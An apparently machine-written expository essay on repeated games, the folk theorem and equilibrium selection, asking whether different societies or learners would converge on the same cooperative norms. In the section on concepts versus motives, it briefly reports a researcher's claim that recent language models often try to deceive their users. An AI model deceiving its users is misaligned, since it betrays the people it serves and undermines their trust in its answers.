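# Folk Theorems, Many Equilibria and Whether Cooperative Norms Converge

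## Why many equilibria trouble the idea of a universal cooperative norm

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. One branch, the theory of repeated games, deals with parties who face the same situation again and again, such as neighbours, trading partners or rival firms. People have more reason to avoid cheating a neighbour than a stranger they may never meet again, because they will need the neighbour's help later. Repeated dealings can therefore make cooperation worthwhile even for people who care nothing for each other.

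Repeated games seldom have a single solution, which makes it harder to argue that cooperative norms are universal. The argument starts from the fact that agents of all kinds commonly meet more than once. If they benefit from cooperating when they do, then people in different societies, learning programs and perhaps members of unknown civilizations might all arrive at the same cooperative norms, much as they might all arrive at arithmetic. But according to the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, patient players can sustain a very wide range of arrangements, some generous and some barely better than open hostility. Two groups could therefore both learn to cooperate and still follow different norms.

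The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) quotes David Hume's account of two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return it, so both lose their harvests. Suppose instead that they farm side by side for thirty years and learn to help each other. They still have to settle whether a day's work repays a day's work or a larger field calls for more, whether illness excuses an absence, and how long a grudge lasts after one of them stays at home. Many different answers would let them bring in the corn, so the value of cooperation does not determine which one they should adopt.

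### Natural abstractions, from gases to morals

The idea of a universal cooperative norm gets much of its appeal from a claim about concepts. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth (2021) proposed that for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system, and that a wide variety of learners will end up using roughly the same summaries. In a box of bouncing balls, for example, chaos soon wipes out any knowledge of each ball's position and speed, while the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed. Any kind of mind that wants to predict how the box affects the rest of the world will track those few quantities.

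Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: that the world abstracts well in this way, that the resulting summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought, and that very different learners converge on them. The first two are empirical. The third is partly mathematical, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025) have since proved some of the relevant theorems in *Natural Latents*.

Norms differ from gases in that their usefulness depends on what other people do. The energy of a box of gas is the same whatever anyone believes about it, so a learner who tracks some other quantity will predict worse and have reason to correct the mistake. A rule for sharing out harvest work is useful only if the neighbour follows it too, and a different rule might have served just as well had the neighbour followed that one. When both rules would work, experience may give people no reason to abandon either.

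*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) nonetheless defends a strong form of moral convergence. It imagines respondents from very different civilizations with no common history, who must each call a kind of behaviour good or bad, trying to match the answer most others will give. It predicts that they would settle on "bad" for stealing. Any group that makes plans needs fairly stable expectations about who controls which resources, and theft disrupts them. A civilization that openly praised theft would have to put a lot of effort into guarding everything from everyone. Respondents who notice that this argument is short and general, while an argument for "good" needs contrived circumstances, will expect others to notice it too.

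This argument is reasonable, but it covers only a one-word verdict ("bad") on a very general description ("stealing"). The essay states that the verdict presupposes no particular system of property, since even a thoroughly communal society has expectations about who may use what. But a village that reallocates its fields every ten years and a village where the eldest child inherits them can both condemn stealing and still disagree about which acts are thefts. The essay also distinguishes between recognizing, endorsing and following a norm. A civilization might work out that most others would say "stealing is bad" and still go on raiding its neighbours.

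### The concept, the motive and the particular norm

Agents could converge on the concept of cooperation, the motive to cooperate or a particular cooperative norm, and evidence of one kind of convergence is weak evidence of the others. An agent has the concept if it can tell a kept bargain from a broken one and see why the difference matters. It has the motive if it is disposed to keep the bargain, whether from goodwill or from fear of the consequences. A particular norm specifies what to do, such as splitting the catch equally, or forgiving a first lapse and punishing a second.

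Someone can understand a concept without being motivated to act on it, as a swindler understands trust. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), a post which argues that learners share concepts when they face similar pressures, observes that people are by instinct neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic, yet have both concepts. In *Dialogue* (2026), the researcher known as davidad argues that recent language models have grasped a natural abstraction of what it means to be good, but grants that they often try to deceive their users and so do not robustly act on it. The other participant denies that humans or models have found any such abstraction, and points out that models give contradictory answers about good policy depending on the prompt. Even if davidad is right that models have grasped the concept, their deception leaves open whether they are motivated to act on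 it.

People can share the ability to learn norms and still learn different ones. Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* describes a study of more than 400 children aged five to thirteen in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and the Shuar communities of Ecuador. The researchers put the children in situations that called for fairness, trust, forgiveness or honesty, and asked children and adults in each community what the right thing to do was. Young children in all the communities behaved similarly, mostly in their own interest. As they grew older, their choices diverged in line with local norms. The self-interest of the youngest children makes it harder to argue that a universal norm of cooperation is present from the start of life.

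### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the theory of cooperation developed around one game, the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, devised it in early 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to testify against each other. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the table, the first number in each pair is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

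| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers stand for whatever the players care about, selfish or not. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in either case, and by the same reasoning so does Column. They end with 1 each when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other would be better than mutual defection but still worse than mutual cooperation, since a player who alternates between 5 and 0 averages 2.5.

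When the game is played once, mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A player who switches alone from mutual defection to cooperation falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone to defection rises from 3 to 5. The single-play game therefore doesn't have the problem of many equilibria. But an equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and this one gives each player 1 instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

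### What repetition adds

Suppose now that the same two players meet repeatedly and remember what happened. The interaction they repeat is called the stage game. A strategy now specifies what a player does after every possible history.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and the same payoff a round later is worth 2.43. δ can also be read as the probability that there will be a next round, and the mathematics is much the same either way. When δ is close to 0, the players are in effect meeting once. As δ approaches 1, a defection that gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) becomes a worse and worse choice if it loses 2 points in each later round (1 instead of 3).

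Cooperation depends on the game being open-ended. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly a hundred rounds. In the last round, cooperating can't earn any later reward, so both defect. Both can foresee this in the ninety-ninth round, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, doesn't require a known number of rounds, only an upper limit that both players know and know each other to know. It also requires each player to keep believing that the other is rational, even after a long run of cooperation that rational players should never have begun.

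Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair sometimes cooperated, although reasoning backwards from the last round would have led them to defect throughout. Nash commented on a draft of their report that people cannot reason backwards through so long a game. He added that when the end is uncertain, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation.

A few strategies recur throughout the literature:

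- Always defect: the player defects in every round, whatever the other does.
- Grim trigger: the player cooperates until the other defects once, and defects for ever after.
- Tit-for-tat: the player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move.
- Generous tit-for-tat: the player follows tit-for-tat but, with some fixed probability, answers a defection with cooperation.
- Win-stay lose-shift: the player repeats the last move if it brought 5 or 3 and changes it if it brought 1 or 0.

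If both players always defect, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the bad equilibrium of the single game remains an equilibrium when the game is repeated. If both players are patient, it is also an equilibrium for both to use grim trigger or for both to use tit-for-tat, and either way they earn 3 in every round. Other equilibria lie between these extremes, with the players cooperating in any given fraction of the rounds. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but also raises the question of which equilibrium the players will reach. Game theorists call whatever settles that question equilibrium selection.

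Tit-for-tat's success in computer tournaments is good evidence that reciprocity does well in many populations, but it does not show that reciprocity must take that form. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit-for-tat won, and the eight entries that were never the first to defect took the top eight places, an encouraging result for anyone hoping to find one cooperative rule that suits all opponents. Tit-for-tat won again in a second tournament of 63 entries, all submitted by people who had seen the first results. But a strategy's score depends on the strategies it meets. Against opponents who ignore what has happened, nothing beats constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dilemma, tit-for-tat came only fourteenth of fifty in a close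 replication some twenty years later. Other researchers found that two strategies overtook it when they split the original entries into groups and held a final among the winners.

### Norms, conventions and plain habits

People in two places can behave similarly without sharing a norm. Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning. Nearly everyone in a society may do it, but each person would continue even if the others stopped. The effect of sugar on teeth is enough to explain the pattern. Learners in the same environment will probably come to behave the same way, but this kind of convergence has little to do with rules between people.

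A convention is a regularity that people follow because others follow it, when a different regularity would also have worked. Sign languages and table settings are examples. Once a convention is in place, people have little reason to break it, because they want above all to match everyone else.

A social norm is a regularity of behavior that a group's members maintain through their reactions to conformity and violation. Following it typically requires some sacrifice, so people are tempted to break it even when everyone else complies. On Bicchieri's account, people follow such a norm provided they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to do so and may punish them if they don't. Where these expectations hold, they change people's preferences and turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game with two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Repetition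 can produce the same two equilibria without changing anyone's preferences, because other players' reactions affect payoffs in later rounds.

Observation alone can miss a norm. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could create a debt by offering help. An observer would have seen very little reciprocity among them, although a norm of reciprocity explained much of what they did.

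The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports the hypothesis that cooperative norms emerge in close-knit groups whose members interact continually, which gives some support to the idea of a universal cooperative norm. The same entry treats norms as solutions specific to a group and notes that ideas of fair behaviour often vary with culture. Both can be true, and how far each holds has to be determined case by case.

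The same questions apply to a pair of players in a laboratory, a farming district with a customary crop share, and a population of language models inventing names. How many equilibria does the interaction have? What determines which one the players reach: the payoffs, their habits of learning, something that stands out to all of them, or an early accident? Would another group starting afresh reach the same one? If the payoffs alone determine the equilibrium, separate groups that face the same payoffs should end up with the same norm, but if an early accident determines it, they may have only the fact that they cooperate in common.

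## The folk theorem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many equilibria, and the folk theorem describes the average payoffs they can produce. These payoffs can divide the gains from cooperation equally or very unequally.

### Which payoffs players can sustain

The theorem is about average payoffs per round. A payoff of 3 in every round has a discounted sum of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). Multiplying a discounted sum by (1 − δ) gives an average, here 3, on the same scale as the payoffs of the stage game.

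A pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing the four outcomes of the stage game, for example by cycling through them or by tossing a public coin before each round. It is individually rational if it gives each player more than the minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Column hurts Row most by defecting. Row's best response is to defect as well, which earns 1, so the minmax payoff is 1 for each player.

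A player who makes the best response in every round gets at least the minmax payoff, so no equilibrium gives anyone less. The folk theorem is the converse, that for any feasible and individually rational pair of average payoffs, some equilibrium yields that pair if δ is close enough to 1. This version assumes, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) do in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, that the players can condition their moves on a public random signal. Without one, they can still get as close as they like to the target payoffs by cycling through different pairs of moves.

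On a graph, the feasible pairs fill a four-sided figure with corners at (5, 0), (3, 3), (0, 5) and (1, 1). Removing the parts where someone gets less than 1 leaves a kite with corners at (1, 1), (13/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 13/3). At (13/3, 1), player 1 gets as much as possible without pushing player 2 below 1. The players would reach this corner if both cooperated a third of the time and only player 2 cooperated the rest of the time. The theorem covers the inside of the kite and the two outer edges that meet at (3, 3). It leaves out points where someone gets exactly 1, although (1, 1) is still an equilibrium payoff, reached when both players always defect.

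Many outcomes remain even if we require that the players waste nothing. Along the outer edges, neither player can gain unless the other loses, and the payoffs there range from equal shares to almost everything for one player. Requiring the outcome to be "cooperative" doesn't narrow the choice to one either. In *War and Peace*, his Nobel lecture on repeated games, Aumann (2005) uses the word for any outcome on which no player can guarantee an improvement. By that definition, a split of 4 and 1.5 is as cooperative as 3 and 3.

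### Fair and unfair norms

Suppose both players use grim trigger. Continuing to cooperate is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 1/2, the gain from defecting equals the loss. The defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each later round, and those losses are worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2, today. The threshold depends on the payoffs. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, uses a dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 7, defecting against a cooperator gives 8 and mutual defection gives 0. A defector then gains only 1 point now and loses 7 in each later round, so δ need only reach 1/8.

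Under one unfair norm, player 1 cooperates in every round, while player 2 cooperates in odd-numbered rounds and defects in even-numbered ones. If either departs from this pattern, both defect for ever. Player 1 earns 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, and player 2 earns 3, 5, 3, 5. As δ approaches 1, their averages approach 1.5 and 4.

The binding constraint is player 1's temptation in the odd-numbered rounds, when both are supposed to cooperate. From such a round on, compliance is worth 3 + 3δ² + 3δ⁴ + …, or 3/(1 − δ²), and defection is again worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ²) gives the condition

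3 ≥ 5 + δ − 4δ², or 4δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0.

The norm holds when δ is at least (1 + √33)/8, about 0.84. At δ = 0.9, player 1 gets 15.8 by complying and 14 by defecting, and so complies. At δ = 0.8, player 1 gets 8.3 by complying and 9 by defecting, so the norm fails.

The remaining constraints are weaker. In even-numbered rounds player 1 gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting, but a better round comes next, so player 1 complies once δ reaches 1/2. Player 2 has a reason to deviate only in odd-numbered rounds, and complies at any δ above about 0.37 because player 2 has much more to lose.

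Player 1 would prefer an equal norm but can't bring one about alone. Player 2 cannot distinguish a defection meant as a protest from any other, and the response to both is permanent defection, which leaves player 1 with 1 a round instead of about 1.5. (Whether two people who could talk things over would really go on punishing each other is a separate problem, which theories of renegotiation address.)

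The table compares these two norms with three others. Under each norm, players defect forever after any departure from the pattern. The averages are for very patient players.

| Pattern | Player 1's average | Player 2's average | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| The players take turns exploiting each other | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Player 1 always cooperates, player 2 every second round | 1.5 | 4 | 0.84 |
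| Both cooperate in every tenth round and otherwise defect | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Turn-taking requires less patience than full cooperation. The victim in a given round gives up only 1 point by cooperating (0 instead of 1), while a player in mutual cooperation gives up 2 (3 instead of 5). Players with δ between 0.25 and 0.5 can therefore sustain turn-taking but not unbroken cooperation. When δ is above 0.93, all five patterns are equilibria, and so are infinitely many others. Greater patience makes cooperation easier to sustain, but it also increases the number of norms that could sustain it.

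### Making the threats credible

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew the basic result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. According to Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, some of the ideas appear in Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), and Robert Aumann gave the first formal definition of the repeated game in 1959.

In the original proof, all players follow a sequence of moves that yields the target average payoffs. If one deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. The deviator gains a limited amount once and loses something in every later round. As δ approaches 1, the total loss grows without limit and eventually outweighs the gain. The strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, but the proof doesn't show whether the others would carry out the punishment if they had to.

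Aumann's lecture gives an example of a threat that a player would do better not to carry out. Rowena chooses between a division that gives her and Colin 10 each and one that gives her 100 and Colin 1. At the same time, Colin chooses whether to accept the division or cancel it. Canceling leaves both with nothing. If Colin threatens to cancel every division after a greedy one, Rowena does best to divide evenly, provided δ is at least 0.9. But if she is greedy anyway, carrying out the threat costs Colin money in every round, so he would do better to drop it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium has to remain an equilibrium after every possible history, so it excludes empty threats like this.

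Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a milder threat, a permanent return to an equilibrium of the stage game. Nobody gains by departing alone from such an equilibrium, so the threat is credible. It can support any outcome that is better for everyone than the stage-game equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, these outcomes make up the whole kite, because mutual defection, the stage-game equilibrium, gives each player the minmax payoff. Grim trigger and the unfair norm above are therefore subgame-perfect as they stand. Friedman's method does not help Colin, though, because the only equilibrium of his stage game with Rowena gives her 100, and returning to it would reward her greed.

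In 1976 Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, found a way to make harsher threats credible. The other players punish a deviator only until the deviation has become unprofitable. Anyone who fails to help punish the deviator is punished next, as is anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. Aumann compares this to a driver who doesn't offer a policeman a bribe for fear that the policeman will report it, and a policeman who doesn't accept one for fear that the driver will report it. The same method can uphold almost any rule in a group, whether or not the rule is useful.

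Their proof assumes that players don't discount the future, and Fudenberg and Maskin showed that it can fail if they do. In their example, a punisher loses 2 points in each round of punishment while the victim gets 0. To make someone accept that loss, the others must threaten a longer punishment. Whoever carries out the longer punishment loses even more, so the others must threaten an even longer one to enforce it. This sequence can continue forever without discounting, but with discounting, rounds in the distant future count for almost nothing, so at some point lengthening the punishment no longer makes it severe enough.

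For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin replaced this sequence with a single fixed-length punishment. After any deviation, each player holds the other to the minmax payoff for a set number of rounds, and then both return to the original path. If either stops early, the punishment restarts. A player who stops early earns at most the minmax payoff in that round and delays the return to the original path. Both therefore complete the punishment, and the theorem holds for every two-player game.

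### Three or more players

With three players the theorem can fail, even if they are very patient. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, each player picks one of two options, and all three receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so the minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4.

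The reason is that some player can always get a reasonable payoff by deviating. However the players randomize, at least two of them choose the same option with probability at least 1/2 each. The third player can choose that option too and get at least 1/4 in the current round. Let *a* be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium. The deviator then gets at least (1 − δ)/4 from the current round and at least δ*a* from later rounds. Since no player can gain by deviating from the worst equilibrium, *a* must be at least (1 − δ)/4 + δ*a*, and therefore at least 1/4.

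The three players always receive the same payoff, so they can't punish one player without punishing themselves equally, or reward the punishers separately. Fudenberg and Maskin exclude such cases by requiring the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. For three players, the set must be a solid body, not a line or a flat surface, so that each player's payoff can be adjusted separately.

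Given that room, the strategies can reward players for punishing a deviator. The other players minmax the deviator for long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, and then everyone moves to a new path on which each punisher earns a small bonus that the deviator doesn't get. A punisher who shirks becomes the next target and loses the bonus. The punishment lasts for a limited number of rounds while the bonus lasts forever, so a sufficiently patient player is willing to punish. Later work weakened the requirement. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) shows that it is enough for no two players to have equivalent interests, meaning that no player's payoffs are just a rescaled version of another's.

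### What a finite record can reveal

Nobody observes average payoffs over an endless game, so Rasmusen asked what equilibrium implies about players' moves over a limited period, and found that it implies almost nothing. If a game meets the conditions of the theorem and the players are patient enough, any finite sequence of moves is part of some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The proof requires two equilibria, one of which is better for every player than the other. The players are assigned any finite sequence of moves. If everyone follows it to the end, they then play the better equilibrium. If anyone deviates, they switch at once to the worse one. A player can gain only a limited amount by deviating during the sequence, but the loss afterwards has no limit, so patient players follow the sequence.

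Rasmusen illustrates this with a strange five-round pattern. Both players defect in the first round, only player 1 cooperates in the second, only player 2 in the third and fourth, and only player 1 in the fifth. From then on both cooperate, unless someone has broken the pattern, in which case both defect for ever. With this report's payoffs, the pattern is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for ordinary cooperation. Within the five rounds, the constraint is tightest in the third, when player 2 must cooperate alone for two rounds before getting anything back.

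A player may even earn less than the minmax payoff for a while, as player 2 does in the third and fourth rounds, because the theorem limits only the average payoff over the whole game. So if two communities behave very differently over a few years, an observer can't infer from this that one of them has yet to reach equilibrium.

Not every strategy is part of an equilibrium, however. If both players use tit-for-tat and one of them defects once, they take turns retaliating and, if they are patient, average about 2.5 each. The injured player could restore cooperation by ignoring the defection, and prefers to do so if δ is above 2/3. Tit-for-tat's threat to retaliate is then not credible, although other strategies can credibly support the same cooperative behaviour.

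### Shorter games and changing patience

The theorem assumes steady patience as well as an open-ended future, and it can fail if patience declines. Benoît and Krishna describe a dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0 and a lone cooperator loses 3. The discount factor starts high and declines towards 1/2, as slowly as one likes. Constant defection is the only equilibrium if a lone defector gets 5, but if a lone defector gets 4, patient players can again sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs.

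The difference arises late in the game, when δ is close to 1/2 and all future cooperation is worth only slightly more than 2. A defector who gets 5 instead of 2 gains 3, so cooperation must eventually fail, and backward induction then rules it out from the start. A defector who gets 4 gains only 2, which is never quite enough to make defection worthwhile. A small change in one payoff therefore determines whether the game has one equilibrium or a region of them.

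Doubt about the other player's rationality can bring cooperation back into a game with a known last round. If there is a small chance that an opponent is committed to some strategy regardless of the payoff, rational players may cooperate for most of a long game to avoid ruling that possibility out. Economists found this attractive partly because their examples had far fewer equilibria than the infinitely repeated game. But Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the outcome depends on the kind of irrationality the players suspect. A theorist can come arbitrarily close to any payoffs in the folk theorem's region by varying the kind of irrationality, even while keeping its probability as small as desired. To select an equilibrium, the theorist therefore still has to decide which kind of irrationality to assume.

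### When players cannot see everything

The proofs so far assume that every player sees what the others have done. The range of equilibria is often the same when players have less information. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study players who agree to randomize in certain proportions but see only the resulting moves. If someone agrees to defect a fifth of the time, a single defection doesn't show that they cheated. The players therefore run a statistical test on each other's record and switch permanently to punishment once the evidence of cheating is strong enough.

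With such tests, patient players can come close to any feasible and individually rational payoffs, under a slightly relaxed definition of equilibrium that disregards very improbable histories. The design of the test matters, however. A test that runs continuously can cap the probability of ever punishing an innocent player, but it guards only against cheats who deviate in the same way in every round. Testing the record in separate batches catches any pattern of cheating and makes the threats credible, at the price of losing that overall cap. (Mistakes in carrying out a move raise further difficulties for particular strategies such as tit-for-tat.)

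*A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) considers players who observe and talk to only their neighbours in a network. It shows that a folk theorem holds if and only if the network would stay connected after the removal of any one player. In such a network, no single player can block news of a deviation from reaching the rest.

### Large populations and a few bad apples

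Cooperation is much more fragile in a large population of strangers. Suppose that people meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma without learning whom they are facing. Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed in earlier work that such people can still cooperate, through contagion. Anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone, so a single defection eventually destroys cooperation throughout the population, and fear of this deters people from defecting. But one person who always defects, whatever the consequences, would set off the collapse.

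Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that no cleverer scheme can solve the problem. They assumed that some players always defect and that the number of such players is uncertain, with any given number about as likely as that number plus one, as when each person independently has the same small chance of always defecting. As the population grows, the rational players defect almost all the time in every equilibrium, however patient they are and even if everyone can see what the whole population is doing.

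If a rational player imitates a bad apple, the rest of the population sees exactly what it would see with one more bad apple and one fewer rational player. Those two numbers of bad apples are about equally likely, so the others' behaviour changes little on average, and the imitator can expect to do about as well as a real bad apple. In equilibrium, rational players can't gain by imitating bad apples, so bad apples can't do much better than rational players. But in a prisoner's dilemma among strangers, a defector always does better than a cooperator, so the bad apples' advantage can be small only if the rational players hardly ever cooperate.

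A few bad apples are enough for this to matter. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 1 and players in a large population are bad apples independently of one another. If there is one bad apple on average, bad apples can outperform rational players by at most about 0.37. If there are a hundred on average, the limit is about 0.04. In this setting, separate populations should converge on defection.

The crucial assumption is anonymity. In *Social norms and choice*, Hasker (2007) proves a folk theorem for populations of any size in which people know the social status of those they meet. In an earlier scheme of Kandori's, anyone who deviated had to cooperate for two rounds while their partner defected. Hasker points out that this makes deviators attractive partners, so if people can choose whom to deal with, some will seek them out, and a player may gain by deviating again. In Hasker's own scheme, others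 first refuse to deal with a deviator for a period, and when two deviators meet, only the more recent one is punished.

Identifying people is not always enough to sustain cooperation, though. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that cooperation survives a few bad apples only if the others can push a defector's payoff below the population's average. In a prisoner's dilemma with known partners, they can do this by cooperating with each other and defecting against the offender. Contributions to a public good are harder to sustain, because a person who contributes nothing still benefits from what the rest provide. In a large population, involuntary fines on those who contribute nothing solve this problem, but monetary rewards for contributors don't, because they only move money from one member to another.

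### Many equilibria without any conflict of interest

There can be many equilibria even when people can't directly help or harm each other. Luo and Wolitzky (2026), in *Folk Theorems for Social Learning*, study people who each receive one private clue about the world, such as whether a new farming technique works, and then repeatedly make choices that the others can see. Each person's payoff depends only on their own choice and the facts, so other people matter only because their choices may reveal their clues.

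Large groups of patient people can still end up in a good or a bad equilibrium. In a good one, they pool their information and do almost as well as if they knew the truth. This is possible even when nobody's own clue is strong enough to justify trying the technique, because a few people act on their clues anyway in the hope of persuading others to reveal theirs. In a bad one, people do about as well as if each had learned alone, even though following their own clues would have revealed the truth. Each person holds back because, if they act on their clue, the others will wait longer to act on theirs. Luo and Wolitzky prove that the good equilibrium exists in settings with two possible facts, two clues and two choices, and in a broader class of settings if the participants can receive coordinated private messages.

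### Whether the theorem has empirical content

If nearly everything is an equilibrium, the theorem may tell us little about the real world. Enfascination's *Economic game theory’s “folk theorem” is not empirically relevant*, a blog post by a researcher who studies learning in repeated games, argues that no observation could refute the theorem, because a game theorist can always reply that it allowed for whatever people did. The post quotes Fisher (1989), who in *Games Economists Play* put the theorem crudely as the claim that "anything that one might imagine as sensible" can be the answer.

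This criticism is right about using the theorem to explain behaviour after the fact, and Rasmusen's result strengthens it. But the theorem describes what is possible, not what will happen. Aumann summarized it as "Repetition Enables Cooperation" and treated the choice among cooperative outcomes as a further task. Rasmusen considers the theorem useful as a warning. A modeller who finds an appealing equilibrium in an endless game has shown very little without a reason to expect it over the many others.

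The theory behind the theorem does exclude some behaviour when players are impatient. In the shared game, a player who cooperates gives up at least 1 point in that round. In later rounds, a player can get at most 13/3 a round in any equilibrium, and a defector can always secure 1, so cooperating can gain a player at most (10/3) × δ/(1 − δ). If δ is below 3/13, about 0.23, this gain is smaller than the point given up, and neither player ever cooperates in any equilibrium. Regular cooperation among players known to be this impatient and to care only about these payoffs would count against the theory.

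Predicting what patient players will do requires further assumptions. Sorin distinguishes enabling cooperation, which means showing that players could end up cooperating, from enforcing it, which means showing that they will. Aumann and Sorin proved an enforcement result in 1989 for two-player games in which the players' interests coincide. Even for these games, they had to assume that strategies rely on limited memory and that each player allows for a small chance that the other is an unexpected type.

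## The prisoner's dilemma when complex strategies are costly

Assuming that players prefer simple strategies might narrow the set of equilibria. Many equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma require players to count rounds, watch for defections and remember past ones, which takes effort. If players avoid effort that doesn't raise their payoffs, many of the folk theorem's equilibria disappear, including some of the most familiar cooperative ones.

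### Strategies as machines

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, represented each strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move. After every round, the current state and the other player's last move determine the next state. Rubinstein measured a strategy's complexity by the number of states in its automaton.

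| Strategy | State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Hostile (start) | Defect | Hostile | Hostile |
| Grim trigger | Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
| | Hostile | Defect | Hostile | Hostile |
| Tit-for-tat | Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
| | Hostile | Defect | Friendly | Hostile |

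Grim trigger and tit-for-tat each have two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. They differ in a single transition: if the opponent cooperates while the strategy is defecting, tit-for-tat returns to cooperating and grim trigger keeps defecting. A strategy that punishes a defection for exactly three rounds and then forgives it needs four states, one for cooperating and one for each round of punishment.

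Limiting players to such machines hardly affects the folk theorem. A machine can have one state for each position in a repeating pattern and one more for permanent punishment, so the pattern can be as long as the players like. The result changes when players also prefer simpler machines. In Rubinstein's model, players care first about their long-run average payoff, so a few bad rounds at the start don't matter. If two machines earn the same average, players prefer the one with fewer states. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because, as in dictionary order, the second criterion matters only when the first is tied.

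### Why unused threats disappear

Suppose both players use grim trigger. They cooperate in every round and earn 3, and neither machine ever enters its hostile state. Player 1 could therefore switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates, which also earns 3 and is simpler. But then player 2 can defect in every round and earn 5 without being punished. Grim trigger is a best reply to itself if complexity doesn't matter, but not if players prefer the simpler of two equally profitable machines. Tit-for-tat fails for the same reason. Rubinstein compares this to the way institutions and human abilities decay when people don't use them regularly.

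Punishment can survive if the players use it at the start. In *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, Muhammad and Joseph (2026) analyse what they call a password machine. It defects for a fixed number of rounds, checks that the other player does the same, and then cooperates for as long as the other does. After any departure from this pattern, it restarts from the first defection. Two machines with a two-round password defect twice and cooperate from the third round on, so each has a long-run average payoff of 3.

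Neither player can now save a state without earning less. A machine with only two states can't defect twice in response to two defections and then switch to cooperation, so it never settles into cooperating with the other machine. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always defects faces a repeating cycle of two defections and one cooperative move, and averages (1 + 1 + 5)/3, or about 2.33. A one-round password would be too short at these payoffs, because a constant defector would average (1 + 5)/2, or 3, which is as much as a cooperator earns, and would need only one state.

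### From a region to two lines

Penalizing complexity also rules out patterns in which one player's move changes while the other's stays the same. In one of the unfair norms from the previous section, player 1 cooperates in every round and player 2 in every second round, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. To enforce this norm, player 1 has to know in which rounds player 2 should cooperate. But player 1 makes the same move in both kinds of round, and so earns just as much with one cooperative state as with two. With only one, player 1 can't tell a permitted defection from a forbidden one, and player 2 can then defect all the time. Opening with a password doesn't help, because player 1 can keep the password and still merge the two cooperative states.

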